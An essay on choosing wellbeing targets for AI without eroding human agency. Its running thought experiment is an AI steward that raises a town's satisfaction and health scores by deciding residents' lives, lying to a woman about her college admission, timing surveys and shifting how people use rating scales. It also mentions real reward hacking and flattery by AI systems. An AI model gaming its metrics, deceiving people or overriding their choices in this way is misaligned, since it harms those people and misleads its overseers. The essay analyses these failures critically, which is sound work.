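# Specifying AI Objectives for Human Wellbeing Without Hollowing Out Human Agency

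## What does it mean to meet a wellbeing target and still ruin lives?

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that health is only part of it. An AI system meant to improve well-being needs a target, which is the quantity its makers train or instruct it to raise. Well-being can't be measured directly, so in practice the target is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it, such as a survey answer or a medical record. The system could raise the proxy while people lose their agency, meaning their ability to form their own aims and act on them effectively.

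In an invented example, a town of 20,000 people hands its clinics, housing, buses, school places and job centre to an AI steward, a system charged with looking after residents' well-being. The council scores the steward on healthy life expectancy and mean life satisfaction, with residents rating their lives as a whole from 0 to 10. Eight years later, mean satisfaction has risen from 6.9 to 7.8 and healthy life expectancy by three years. The steward achieved this by making most of the residents' decisions, and hardly anyone complains. It picks their jobs and flats, books their check-ups and plans their meals. It closed the quarry where teenagers used to climb, and it stopped lending to people who wanted to open shops, because many new shops fail and failure makes people miserable. When two neighbours begin to quarrel, it moves one of them.

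No such steward exists, but the idea behind it has serious advocates. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes measures of flourishing as success criteria for AI, arguing that AI amplifies whatever narrow proxy it is given, such as engagement or revenue. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* similarly argues that developers might do better to measure well-being, even without an agreed theory of what it is, because nations that measure GDP pursue GDP and platforms that measure clicks get very good at hooking people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also wants AI to support flourishing, but warns against maximising well-being as a single objective because it is a domain in which people "author their own lives".

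### Three ways to get a good score and a bad result

The number may stop tracking well-being. Suppose the steward discovers that residents rate their lives higher on a sunny weekend just after a tax rebate, and moves the survey to that time. It also runs the clinics, so it can lengthen "healthy life" by diagnosing fewer illnesses. Both figures go up and nobody's life changes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a small real example, in which an AI trained on the score in the racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

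Or the number may be accurate but cover only part of what makes a life go well. Suppose the residents really are content and healthy, but nobody has stood for the council in years, and no one under thirty has ever looked for a job or patched up a quarrel. Neither figure measures what they have lost. Real measures have similar gaps. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people who live without ordinary paid work, reports that day-to-day mood often holds steady after people lose their jobs while their life satisfaction falls, so a steward that tracked only mood would often miss the harm.

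Satisfaction ratings also miss things, probably including dependence. Chan and colleagues describe Gulf states whose citizens held well-paid public jobs and enjoyed high well-being. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, the states cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to public objections with repression. The parallel with an AI steward is loose, and generous pay may have inflated the earlier well-being. Still, the council can learn very little from a high rating in a good year about what residents could do if the provider changed course.

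Sometimes the outcome is as good as it looks, but the way the steward reached it spoils it. A woman of 24 applies to study engineering in the city, and the college accepts her. The steward predicts that she would be lonely there, so it tells her the college turned her down and finds her work near her sister. Ten years later she is happier than she would have been as an engineer. The same thing can happen in a whole society. Gabriel's example is one that averts violence by making a scapegoat of an innocent person, which could be wrong even if it serves the collective interest. If the scapegoat lives in a town of 20,000 and his rating drops from 8 to 0, the town's mean falls by only 0.0004 points.

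These failures need different remedies. A better-run survey would reveal the convenient timing, and a longer list of questions would reveal the empty council chamber. Questions about how the woman is doing would not reveal the lie about the college, because she is doing well, so someone would have to check what the steward told her.

People care how they arrive at a situation. Chan and colleagues report that between 20 and 30 percent of workers see their retirement as forced, and that voluntary retirees consistently report better physical and mental well-being than those workers, even when researchers control for health, income, job characteristics and life events. Unhappy people may be more likely to call their retirement forced, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A satisfaction score already penalises coercion that people resent, because resentment lowers their ratings, which is partly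 good news for the council. But the score doesn't penalise coercion or deception that people never notice or have stopped minding.

### What well-being might be

Whether the woman in the example has lost any well-being depends on what well-being is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

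Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured the value of an experience by its intensity and duration. On his view, the steward did the woman a favour. J. S. Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of animal pleasure. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked, though they would only seem to be living them. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against dismissing hedonism on a quick reading of that case.

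Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want. The woman wanted to be an engineer, so on this view she lost something, whatever her mood. But simple versions of the theory count too many things as good for a person. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a fierce craving every morning. Taking it daily satisfies a great many desires and seems to do nobody any good. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole solves this problem, but it doesn't help with an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Cases like his motivate the informed-desire version, which holds that the best life is the one a person would want if they knew the facts. A steward that removes options before residents ever learn of them puts those residents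 in the orphan's position.

Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics call this élitist, and philosophers have long argued about what belongs on the list. Some versions include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. If those versions are right, residents whose steward decides everything are worse off in that respect, however they feel.

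Life satisfaction fits none of these families exactly. Chan and colleagues describe it as a considered judgement that people typically reach by comparing their circumstances with their own standards, so it is closest to the desire theories that give weight to a whole life. A person's rating can rise because their circumstances improve or because their standards drop.

A theory of well-being also doesn't settle what the steward may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. Similarly, a hedonist can accept that the lie made the woman better off and still condemn it as a wrong done to her.

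### Feeling in control and being in control

Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, defines the sense of agency as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. This feeling can differ from the control people actually have. A survey of pedestrian crossings in New York found that most of the buttons did nothing because timers ran the lights, yet people still press them. In the 1960s, a sociologist watched cab drivers in St. Louis throw dice harder when they needed a high number and more gently when they needed a low one. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, tracked people's movements while they judged whether they were controlling a cursor, and showed that such illusions can arise simply because people are good at noticing correlations, including ones that occur by chance.

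A satisfaction survey measures only how residents feel, so the steward might try to raise scores by putting sliders on their phones, with labels like "quieter street" and "shorter commute", that are connected to nothing. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. A fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 people each browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that showed random batches. A setting added only about 0.13 points, and the results were also consistent with no effect. Among people who used the fake slider, the estimated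 chance of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 percent.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they preferred unless it actually improved their chances. Giving a town's residents sliders that do nothing therefore looks like a poor way to raise its ratings, though the experiments were short and had low stakes.

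Influence that people fail to notice is a more serious worry. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, researchers asked people to write about social questions with an AI that offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's reported attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of the slant or its effect on them. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman of Cornell University, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. The experiments do not show that people felt as much in control as before, but residents cannot give the steward a lower score for an influence they have not noticed.

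### What the steward is aligned with

In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what it should, but the term doesn't specify what that is. Gabriel distinguished six possible answers, two of which are kinds of preference.

| Target | The AI does | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what someone tells it to do | It raises the two figures by any means the wording allows |
| Expressed intentions | what that person meant | It raises them as the council had in mind, so the survey date stays put |
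| Revealed preferences | what people's behaviour suggests they prefer | It gives residents more of what they already pick |
| Informed preferences | what people would want if rational and informed | It offers the job a resident would choose if she knew about all of them |
| Interests or well-being | what is objectively best for people | It looks after health, education, friendships and autonomy |
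| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | It looks after people within limits, such as a ban on lying to them |

Gabriel finds problems with aligning AI to instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, or interests. Following instructions literally can be disastrous, as it was for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious. Behaviour reflects addiction, spite towards others, and adaptive preferences, which are desires that have shrunk to fit poor circumstances. A fully informed person may still want to harm themselves. Acting in people's interests leaves open how to trade one person's good against another's, and whether a beneficial act, such as punishing a scapegoat, is permissible. Gabriel prefers aligning AI to values, in the form of principles that people with different moral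 beliefs could endorse through a fair process.

The council would probably say that it chose well-being, but only one of its two measures, healthy years, captures what is good for residents "objectively speaking." The other, a satisfaction rating, records each resident's own judgment. Gabriel's examples of objective goods also include autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and the council specified none of them. In practice, it told the steward to raise two figures, an instruction that can be followed as literally as Midas's wish was granted.

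### How a target gets into an AI system

The most direct way is a reward. In reinforcement learning a system tries actions, receives a number after them, and shifts towards whatever brings the largest total over the long run. For the steward the number might be

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i+\lambda h_i\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of residents, $s_i$ is resident $i$'s satisfaction rating, $h_i$ is that resident's years of healthy life, and $\lambda$ is how many points of satisfaction the council thinks a healthy year is worth. No term records who made a decision or whether anyone lied about it. If the lie about the college raises $s_i$ and changes nothing else in the sum, training will favour it.

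Often nobody can write the formula, so developers build a model of human judgement instead. People rate or compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Much chatbot training works this way. The system learns to produce what raters approve of, but raters can judge only what they can see. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from people's behaviour, but many different rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a resident who eats the lunch the steward plans for her may like it, hate cooking, or not know that she can refuse.

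Developers can also write down principles such as "respect residents' choices", have a model grade outputs against them, and use the grades in training. The Gradient suggests that different communities could each write a constitution of this kind, based on their own idea of flourishing. A person or model still has to decide what "respect" requires when a resident is about to make a bad choice.

Gabriel argued in 2020 that reinforcement learning goes most easily with moral theories that maximise something, and that rights may be hard to guarantee in a system built to optimise, because they rule out certain acts however much good those acts would do. "Raise satisfaction" can be used directly as the steward's objective, but "Do not lie to her about the college" is a limit on how the steward may pursue it. If each lie only subtracted a fixed penalty, the steward would still have reason to lie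 whenever doing so raised satisfaction by more than the penalty.

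## Why might happy and healthy people still be living badly?

Suppose the council could measure happiness and health perfectly. Every resident reads the survey question the same way, the steward can't move the survey to a sunny weekend, and the clinics miss no illness. There would still be a moral question about whether people who really are happy and healthy could be living badly. Some economists and philosophers think that happy people, at least, can't be living badly.

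### Happiness as a common currency

The economist Richard Layard has long argued that governments should aim at happiness. In *Happiness and Public Policy*, he pointed out that people in the West were no happier than fifty years earlier, despite huge gains in purchasing power. In *The Case for Wellbeing*, Layard and De Neve (2023) argue more fully that a society's goal should be its people's wellbeing, meaning how people feel about their lives.

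When a policy would improve health but reduce freedom, a government has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Layard and De Neve think it can do this only if it has a single overarching goal. To find that goal, they ask why each good thing is good. They answer that health matters because people feel awful when they are sick, and that most other goods also matter because of how they affect people's experience. They think it is self-evident that feelings matter, so they give no further reason.

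This approach is attractive because it counts everyone equally and lets people apply their own weights when they rate their lives, so no expert has to decide how much friendship matters relative to health care. People in terrible circumstances also mostly give low ratings. In the Gallup World Poll for 2017–2019, the average rating was 7.8 out of 10 in Finland and 2.6 in Afghanistan.

The unit of account is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-year, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Layard and De Neve judge a policy by the total change it makes:

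$$\Delta S=\sum_i\sum_t(1-\delta)^t\,\Delta W_{it}$$

Here $\Delta W_{it}$ is the change in person $i$'s satisfaction $t$ years from now, and $\delta$ is a discount rate of about 1.5 percent a year, applied because the future is uncertain. A government with a fixed budget would fund whatever produced the most WELLBYs for the money. *Cost-Effectiveness and Policy Choice*, a later chapter of the same book, gives rough estimates for Britain. Reducing the number of people in misery by one costs about £180,000 a year by lifting people out of poverty, and about £10,000 by treating depression and anxiety. A finance ministry could not make that comparison if each department reported results in its own units.

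Health services already use a narrower unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). It is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. According to the chapter, NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, required treatments to cost less than about $40,000 per QALY. Layard and De Neve want to extend this kind of test to all public spending, using satisfaction instead of health.

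The steward has done very well by this accounting. Raising mean satisfaction by 0.9 points among 20,000 people produces 18,000 WELLBYs for each year the rise lasts. The council also wouldn't have to choose $\lambda$, its exchange rate between satisfaction and healthy years, because an extra year of life for someone whose satisfaction is 7.8 counts as 7.8 WELLBYs. If the lie about the college made the young woman one point happier for ten years, it produced a little over nine WELLBYs after discounting.

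Layard and De Neve do not think that a high total of happiness justifies every act. They discuss whether a bystander should push a man off a bridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. They argue that millions of people would feel worse about their own lives if such acts became acceptable, so a society that wants happiness needs moral rules and legal rights. This is a good reason not to have a steward that people know to be a liar, but a weaker reason against a lie that nobody ever discovers, because such a lie frightens no one. Layard and De Neve could add that a steward allowed to make exceptions would sooner or later misjudge one or get caught. That is probably true, but it makes the risk the only thing wrong with the lie, and the woman might reasonably think that the steward had wronged her even if there was no risk.

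### Would you plug in?

Nozick's experience machine is a test of whether feelings really are all that matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the version from 1989, which closes off the easy reasons to refuse. People plug in for life, perhaps to experience writing a great poem or being loved in return, and forget that they ever did so. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to look after other people. The argument then goes:

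1. If only experiences matter to how well a person's life goes, nobody has a self-interested reason to refuse a machine that provides better ones.
2. Most people would refuse.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience is good for them.
4. So there is more to well-being than experience.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. As the encyclopedia points out, most people valuing something doesn't prove that it is valuable, so the argument works only if there is no better explanation of why they refuse.

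jzhao.xyz's *Experience machine*, a set of reading notes, lists Nozick's own explanations. People want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, they want to be a certain sort of person, and they want contact with a deeper reality. Nozick also imagined machines that would answer these complaints. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the real world whatever results they would have produced. Nozick found these machines disturbing too, because they would be living people's lives for them. The result machine is the one most like the steward. The town's residents have real jobs, real flats and real friends, but they did little to bring any of it about.

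### Testing the intuition

People might refuse the machine simply because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. To test for this, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all their lives and to decide whether to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives, 13 percent when real life meant a maximum security prison, and 50 percent when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they already have, whether or not it is virtual. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, adds that aversion to risk may also play a part.

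Each version had only 24 students, so the gap between 54 and 50 percent is one person. The prison version is also weak evidence of how much people value reality, because leaving the machine would have meant giving up most of life's pleasures. The Monaco version is more informative, and its result counts against both hedonists and Nozick, because half the students turned down the artist's life even though it was presumably both real and more pleasant.

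Given Nozick's original story, only 16 percent of people accepted the machine, and about a third of those who refused had ignored the story's terms, for example by worrying that the machine would break. Weijers (2014) tried to remove these and other distortions, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports the effect of each change. Removing irrelevant details raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger added 12 more, as did making the stranger equally used to both lives. In the final version, the stranger is Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. A small majority thought he should go back in for good. Weijers concluded that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

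But Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone who thinks reality matters could still send him in because they think pleasure matters more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because it didn't let people give the hedonist's answer, that the lives were equally good. Rowland has a fair defence, since people had to explain their choices and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, they should also have split roughly evenly between the two boxes. A problem that is harder to answer is that anyone even slightly unsure about hedonism should choose reality when they give up nothing by doing so, so Rowland's result can't show how much reality matters to people.

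People who refuse a simulated life might also care more about other people than about reality. When Weijers asked Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, 42 percent thought they should. In a second group, told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68 percent did. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, asks whether wanting to keep existing relationships is a bias. A mother who won't exchange her sons for nicer simulated ones doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

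| Survey | The choice | People | Favoured reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original machine, or real life | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for an unknown real life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for a rich life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | For Boris, a much happier machine life or a real one | 82 | about 45% |
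| Rowland | For Boris, two equally happy lives | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers | A happier life in a machine, or real life | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 | 32% |

Layard and De Neve also reverse the choice in their reply to Nozick. They imagine someone enjoying life in the machine who is offered a real life of solitary confinement in a cell full of rats. Hardly anyone would accept. But this shows only that enough misery can outweigh reality, and someone who values both happiness and reality would make the same choice. They also ask what would be wrong with a drug that improved everyone's mood and had no side effects. People do seem more open to a drug, which would change how they feel but leave them among real people and things. In an experiment by Hindriks and Douven that the encyclopedia describes, changing the machine to a pill raised acceptance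 from 29 to 53 percent.

The town's residents also live in the real world, so an argument about simulated lives applies to most of them only indirectly. It applies more directly to the woman who believes the college rejected her. Her case resembles one by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a businessman is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think he would be better off if the love and respect were real, even if he felt the same.

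None of this shows that the residents made a bad bargain. Someone could care about truth and running their own life, and still give up some of each for three more years of health and nearly a point of satisfaction. But the council's formula gives those losses no weight, so the steward would accept the same bargain for a gain of a hundredth of a point.

### Learning to be content

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives an example that needs no imaginary technology. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but is satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen agrees that the man's happiness is valuable. But if happiness were all that mattered, the man would be doing well, which Sen finds impossible to believe. Even a perfect survey of satisfaction wouldn't detect the problem, because the man really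 is satisfied.

Sen also points out that being happy and valuing something are different. People can sensibly say that they have learned to be happy without something they never got but still value. A woman who always wanted children might feel that way at sixty. The council would learn from her satisfaction rating that she is content, but not that she thinks her life lacks something important.

Measuring wellbeing by desires instead of happiness doesn't solve the problem, because desires adapt too. Sen writes that downtrodden people "come to lack the courage to desire" what luckier people readily want. They may value those things just as much but have no hope of getting them. This distorts comparisons between people. If a steward tried to satisfy the largest possible share of everyone's desires, a destitute man who wanted only bread and a blanket would soon score 100 percent, while his rich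 neighbour who wanted a yacht would still look deprived.

Hedonists have several answers. One, from Layard and De Neve, is that fortunate people adapt too. Suppose a transfer of money at first raises a poor woman's satisfaction by 2 points and lowers a rich man's by 1. If half of each effect wears off as they adapt, she is still up by 1 and he is down by 0.5. The transfer remains worthwhile as long as they adapt at similar rates.

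That works as a defence of redistribution, but adaptation can still change what a government does first, because a policy that brings half the benefit for the same money gets lower priority. *Cost-Effectiveness and Policy Choice* finds poverty relief so expensive partly because relatively few miserable people are poor. If Sen is right, some poor people may be missing from the count of the miserable because they have learned to be content.

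Layard and De Neve also stress that people adapt to some hardships much less than to others. They list mental pain, chronic physical pain, incarceration, torture, indignity and intolerable noise as hard or impossible to get used to, and want governments to prioritize them. These limits to adaptation, along with the low ratings in countries like Afghanistan, suggest that fully contented victims are less common than Sen's example might imply, but even an uncommon case can refute the claim that only happiness matters.

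A hedonist could instead accept that Sen's man is well off, and say that his situation is wrong because exploiting him is unjust. This is consistent, but it gives the council a poor target. A steward could raise satisfaction by improving the schools or by teaching children to expect less from life, and a steward given the hedonist's target would favour the second if it were cheaper.

Desire theorists can appeal to the man's informed desires, if these are also free of the pressures that shaped him. This comes close to what Sen calls a person's values on "serious and fearless reflection". It handles the example but makes the man's real desires much harder to discover. The steward can't learn them by asking him or by watching what he does. It has to guess what he would have wanted after a different upbringing, and different upbringings would have given him different desires.

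Some adaptation is also healthy. A footballer who retires at 35 and comes to love coaching has adjusted her desires to fit her circumstances, and few people would pity her. To distinguish her from the exploited man, Sen needs a standard besides contentment, and he uses what people are able to do and be. A 25-year-old resident who has never looked for a job and doesn't want one may be more like the footballer or more like the exploited man, depending partly on whether he could find a job if he tried. The council can't tell that from his rating of 8.

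### Choosing something other than happiness

People also sometimes choose what they expect to make them less happy. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones, 2012) surveyed about 2,700 people, asking which option in a hypothetical pair they would choose and which they thought would give them greater happiness or satisfaction. One pair was a job paying $80,000 with reasonable hours and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and less sleep.

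On average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time. This supports Layard, since it means that expected happiness is a strong guide to what people choose. But the mismatches followed a pattern. Among options that people expected to make them equally happy, they tended to choose the ones they thought would give them more sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status.

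The researchers compared each person's choice with that person's own prediction of what would make them happier, so these people weren't simply wrong about their happiness. They could have made other mistakes, though, and nobody had to live with the job they picked. Some of their reasons had little to do with their own good. Sen notes that people may choose something for the glory of a football team or the benefit of a great aunt, so putting family first may show generosity rather than what makes the chooser's own life go well. A wish for purpose or control over one's life is harder to explain that way. If the survey's answers carried over to the town, a steward that always gave residents what they expected to make them happiest would go against their choices about one time in six.

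### Healthy years under supervision

Hardly anyone believes that health is all that matters, but the harm in pursuing it alone can be easy to miss. Consider a man of 75 who walks by the river alone, drinks at the pub and cleans his own gutters. If the steward doesn't interfere, he can expect ten more years at a health weight of 0.8, or 8 QALYs. If it locks his door at dusk, puts a camera in every room and sends a carer whenever he goes near the ladder, he can expect twelve years at the same weight, or 9.6 QALYs. At $40,000 per QALY, the extra 1.6 QALYs would justify spending up to $64,000 on these restrictions.

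The QALY doesn't count his loss of freedom because its weight measures his health. A widely used questionnaire for setting that weight, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. He can walk as well behind a locked door as he could by the river. The weight might fall if confinement made him anxious or kept him from his usual activities, but only until he calmed down and got used to spending his evenings indoors. Even if it fell permanently to 0.7, twelve years would come to 8.4 QALYs, more than the 8 he would have had as a free man.

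Health economists could fairly object that they never meant the QALY to measure a whole life. NICE uses it to compare treatments, and a patient who doesn't want a treatment can usually refuse it. The council has given a measure designed for choosing treatments to a steward that also controls the front doors.

How a steward gains healthy years matters too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes Sen's example of a health service that aims only to give everyone an equal chance of a long life. Women generally live longer than men, largely for biological reasons, so the service should favour men to meet that aim. Sen objects that this would be unfair to women, even though it would narrow the gap in life expectancy.

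Adding satisfaction to the target would help with the man of 75, at least at first. Layard and De Neve expect a government that aims at happiness to be wary of bossing people about, because people's satisfaction depends so much on freedom. Wherever possible, they want it to offer opportunities that people can take or leave. If the steward locked up every pensioner tomorrow, ratings would probably collapse, and it would have to stop.

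But this protects people only as long as they mind being supervised. A girl who has worn a tracker since birth may never feel watched, and a man who has spent five years behind a locked door may no longer want to go to the river. The steward can add healthy years to their lives without lowering their satisfaction. Other residents may have good reasons to accept supervision. A frail woman who fears lying on the floor all night after a fall might ask for a camera. She and the man may have identical scores for health and satisfaction, although she asked to be watched and he had no say in being locked in.

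### What is missing?

Happiness and health are probably important parts of a good life, but not the only ones. A hedonist could argue that people who refuse the experience machine are attached to what they know, that those who pity Sen's contented man are confusing injustice with harm, and that those who choose control over happiness are making a mistake. Each explanation is possible, but together they require a great many people to be wrong about their own lives and other people's.

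It is much less clear what else makes a life go well. People who turn down the experience machine may want reality, or they may want their families. Sen's man lacks rest, medical care and a way out of his situation, and any of these might be why his life is going badly. The people in the Benjamin survey gave up happiness for purpose, but also for social status, which a council might not want to promote.

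Desire theorists and objective-list theorists can both object to the lie about the college, but they may disagree about a resident who asks the steward never to tell him bad news and later falls seriously ill. A desire theorist could think the steward's silence is good for the resident because he wants it, while an objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would think he loses something by not knowing.

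## What happens when an AI pushes hard on an imperfect index?

No council can measure happiness and health perfectly, so it relies on an index calculated from survey answers and clinic records. The index may follow residents' lives fairly well as long as nobody is trying to raise it, but it tends to become less reliable once somebody does. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy.

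Examples are much older than AI. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) begins with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared bubonic plague paid a reward for every dead rat. People started breeding rats for the money, so the number of dead rats was no longer a reasonable sign of progress.

An AI steward could go much further than a rat breeder, because it can compare thousands of plans for every street and runs most of the services that produce the numbers.

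### What does an 8 mean?

Satisfaction ratings have no unit. Suppose everyone on Mill Street rates their life 7, while half of Quay Street answers 4 and the other half 9. Mill Street has the higher mean, 7 against 6.5. But from the answers alone, the council knows only that 9 is better than 7 and 7 is better than 4, not by how much. If the step from 4 to 7 is a slight improvement in how people feel and the step from 7 to 9 is a much larger one, the real levels might be 4, 5 and 9. The same answers would then make Quay Street happier on average, 6.5 against 5.

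The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argued that this problem undermines most comparisons of average happiness. Researchers often assume that happiness $H$ in each group follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The same answers fit a stretched scale equally well, on which true happiness is $e^{cH}$ for some positive number $c$. Its average is then

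$$\exp\left(c\mu+\tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

so a group with a lower $\mu$ overtakes the other if its happiness varies more and $c$ is large enough. If the group with the higher mean also varies more, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead. The ranking is safe only when the two variances are exactly equal. Bond and Lang went through nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each, using transformations they considered plausible. Their tests also rejected the assumption that different groups turn feelings into answers in the same way.

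In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald agreed that numerical ratings of feelings have no objective basis but found that they predict what people do. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia, some for decades. People who gave low ratings were more likely to later leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and to end up in hospital. The relationship was close to a straight line, so going from 4 to 5 changed behaviour about as much as going from 7 to 8.

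This makes the extreme stretching in Bond and Lang's argument look less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the chance of leaving a job might not rise evenly with misery either. Still, a council that wants to know whether people are doing badly can probably trust these ratings, at least when nobody gains from changing them.

The steward gains even if residents feel exactly as they did before, as long as it gets them to call a 7 an 8. It could ask them to describe the worst year of their lives just before the survey question. It could teach schoolchildren that a 10 means a life without serious trouble, or print a note beside the scale that people in the next town average 8. Under the accounting that Layard and De Neve propose, a one-point shift across the town would count as 20,000 WELLBYs a year. These residents have only changed how they use the numbers, whereas Sen's exploited man really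 had become content.

Kaiser and Oswald's findings suggest a way to detect this. If residents who now answer 8 leave their jobs and neighbourhoods as often as residents who used to answer 7, residents are probably using the scale differently. But the steward also picks the jobs and flats. Few residents resign, so the council can't tell whether they would like to, though the divorce rate might still provide some evidence.

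### What English hospitals did

People can badly damage an index without any AI. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the targets the British government set for England's health service in the early 2000s. The government published star ratings for each hospital trust, based largely on waiting times, and chief executives of poorly rated trusts could lose their jobs.

Reported waits fell quickly. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, and by spring 2004 only 5.3 percent did. Some of this improvement was surely real and helped patients. But Bevan and Hood documented a good deal of gaming. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, because the clock started only when patients came through the door. Ambulance services had eight minutes to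 reach life-threatening emergencies, and some "corrected" their recorded times so that a suspicious number came in just under the limit. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

The worst case was at Bristol Eye Hospital, which had a target for new patients' appointments but none for follow-ups. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. The hospital's incident records suggested that at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

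Bevan and Hood argued that governing by targets depends on two assumptions: that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and that managers won't game the measure. The waiting ambulances were a case of gaming. Even if Bristol's figures for new appointments were accurate, they were a poor measure of eye care as a whole. Nobody had systematically audited the figures, so Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the national improvement was genuine.

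People's ability to game an index is limited because managers need nurses and clerks to go along with them, and some of them object or talk to a newspaper. In the town, one system books the appointments, keeps the records and reports the results, so it could game the index without their cooperation. AI systems already game their targets in smaller ways, such as when chatbots pad their answers or flatter users. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces this behavior to the same weakness.

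### Leaving one thing out

What happened in Bristol has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the steward has ten units of effort to divide between residents' satisfaction, $s$, and their agency, $a$. The true value of a division is

$$V=\sqrt{s\times a}$$

so residents need some of each. The council scores the steward on $s$ alone.

| Satisfaction | Agency | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.00 |
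| 3 | 7 | 4.58 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.90 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00 |

The best division is 5 and 5, which is worth 5. The steward chooses 10 and 0, which is worth 0. If the town starts at 2 and 8, the score and the true value rise together for the first three units, so the council has every reason to be pleased. The next unit lowers the true value by only 0.1, which nobody would notice, but the last unit lowers it by 3.

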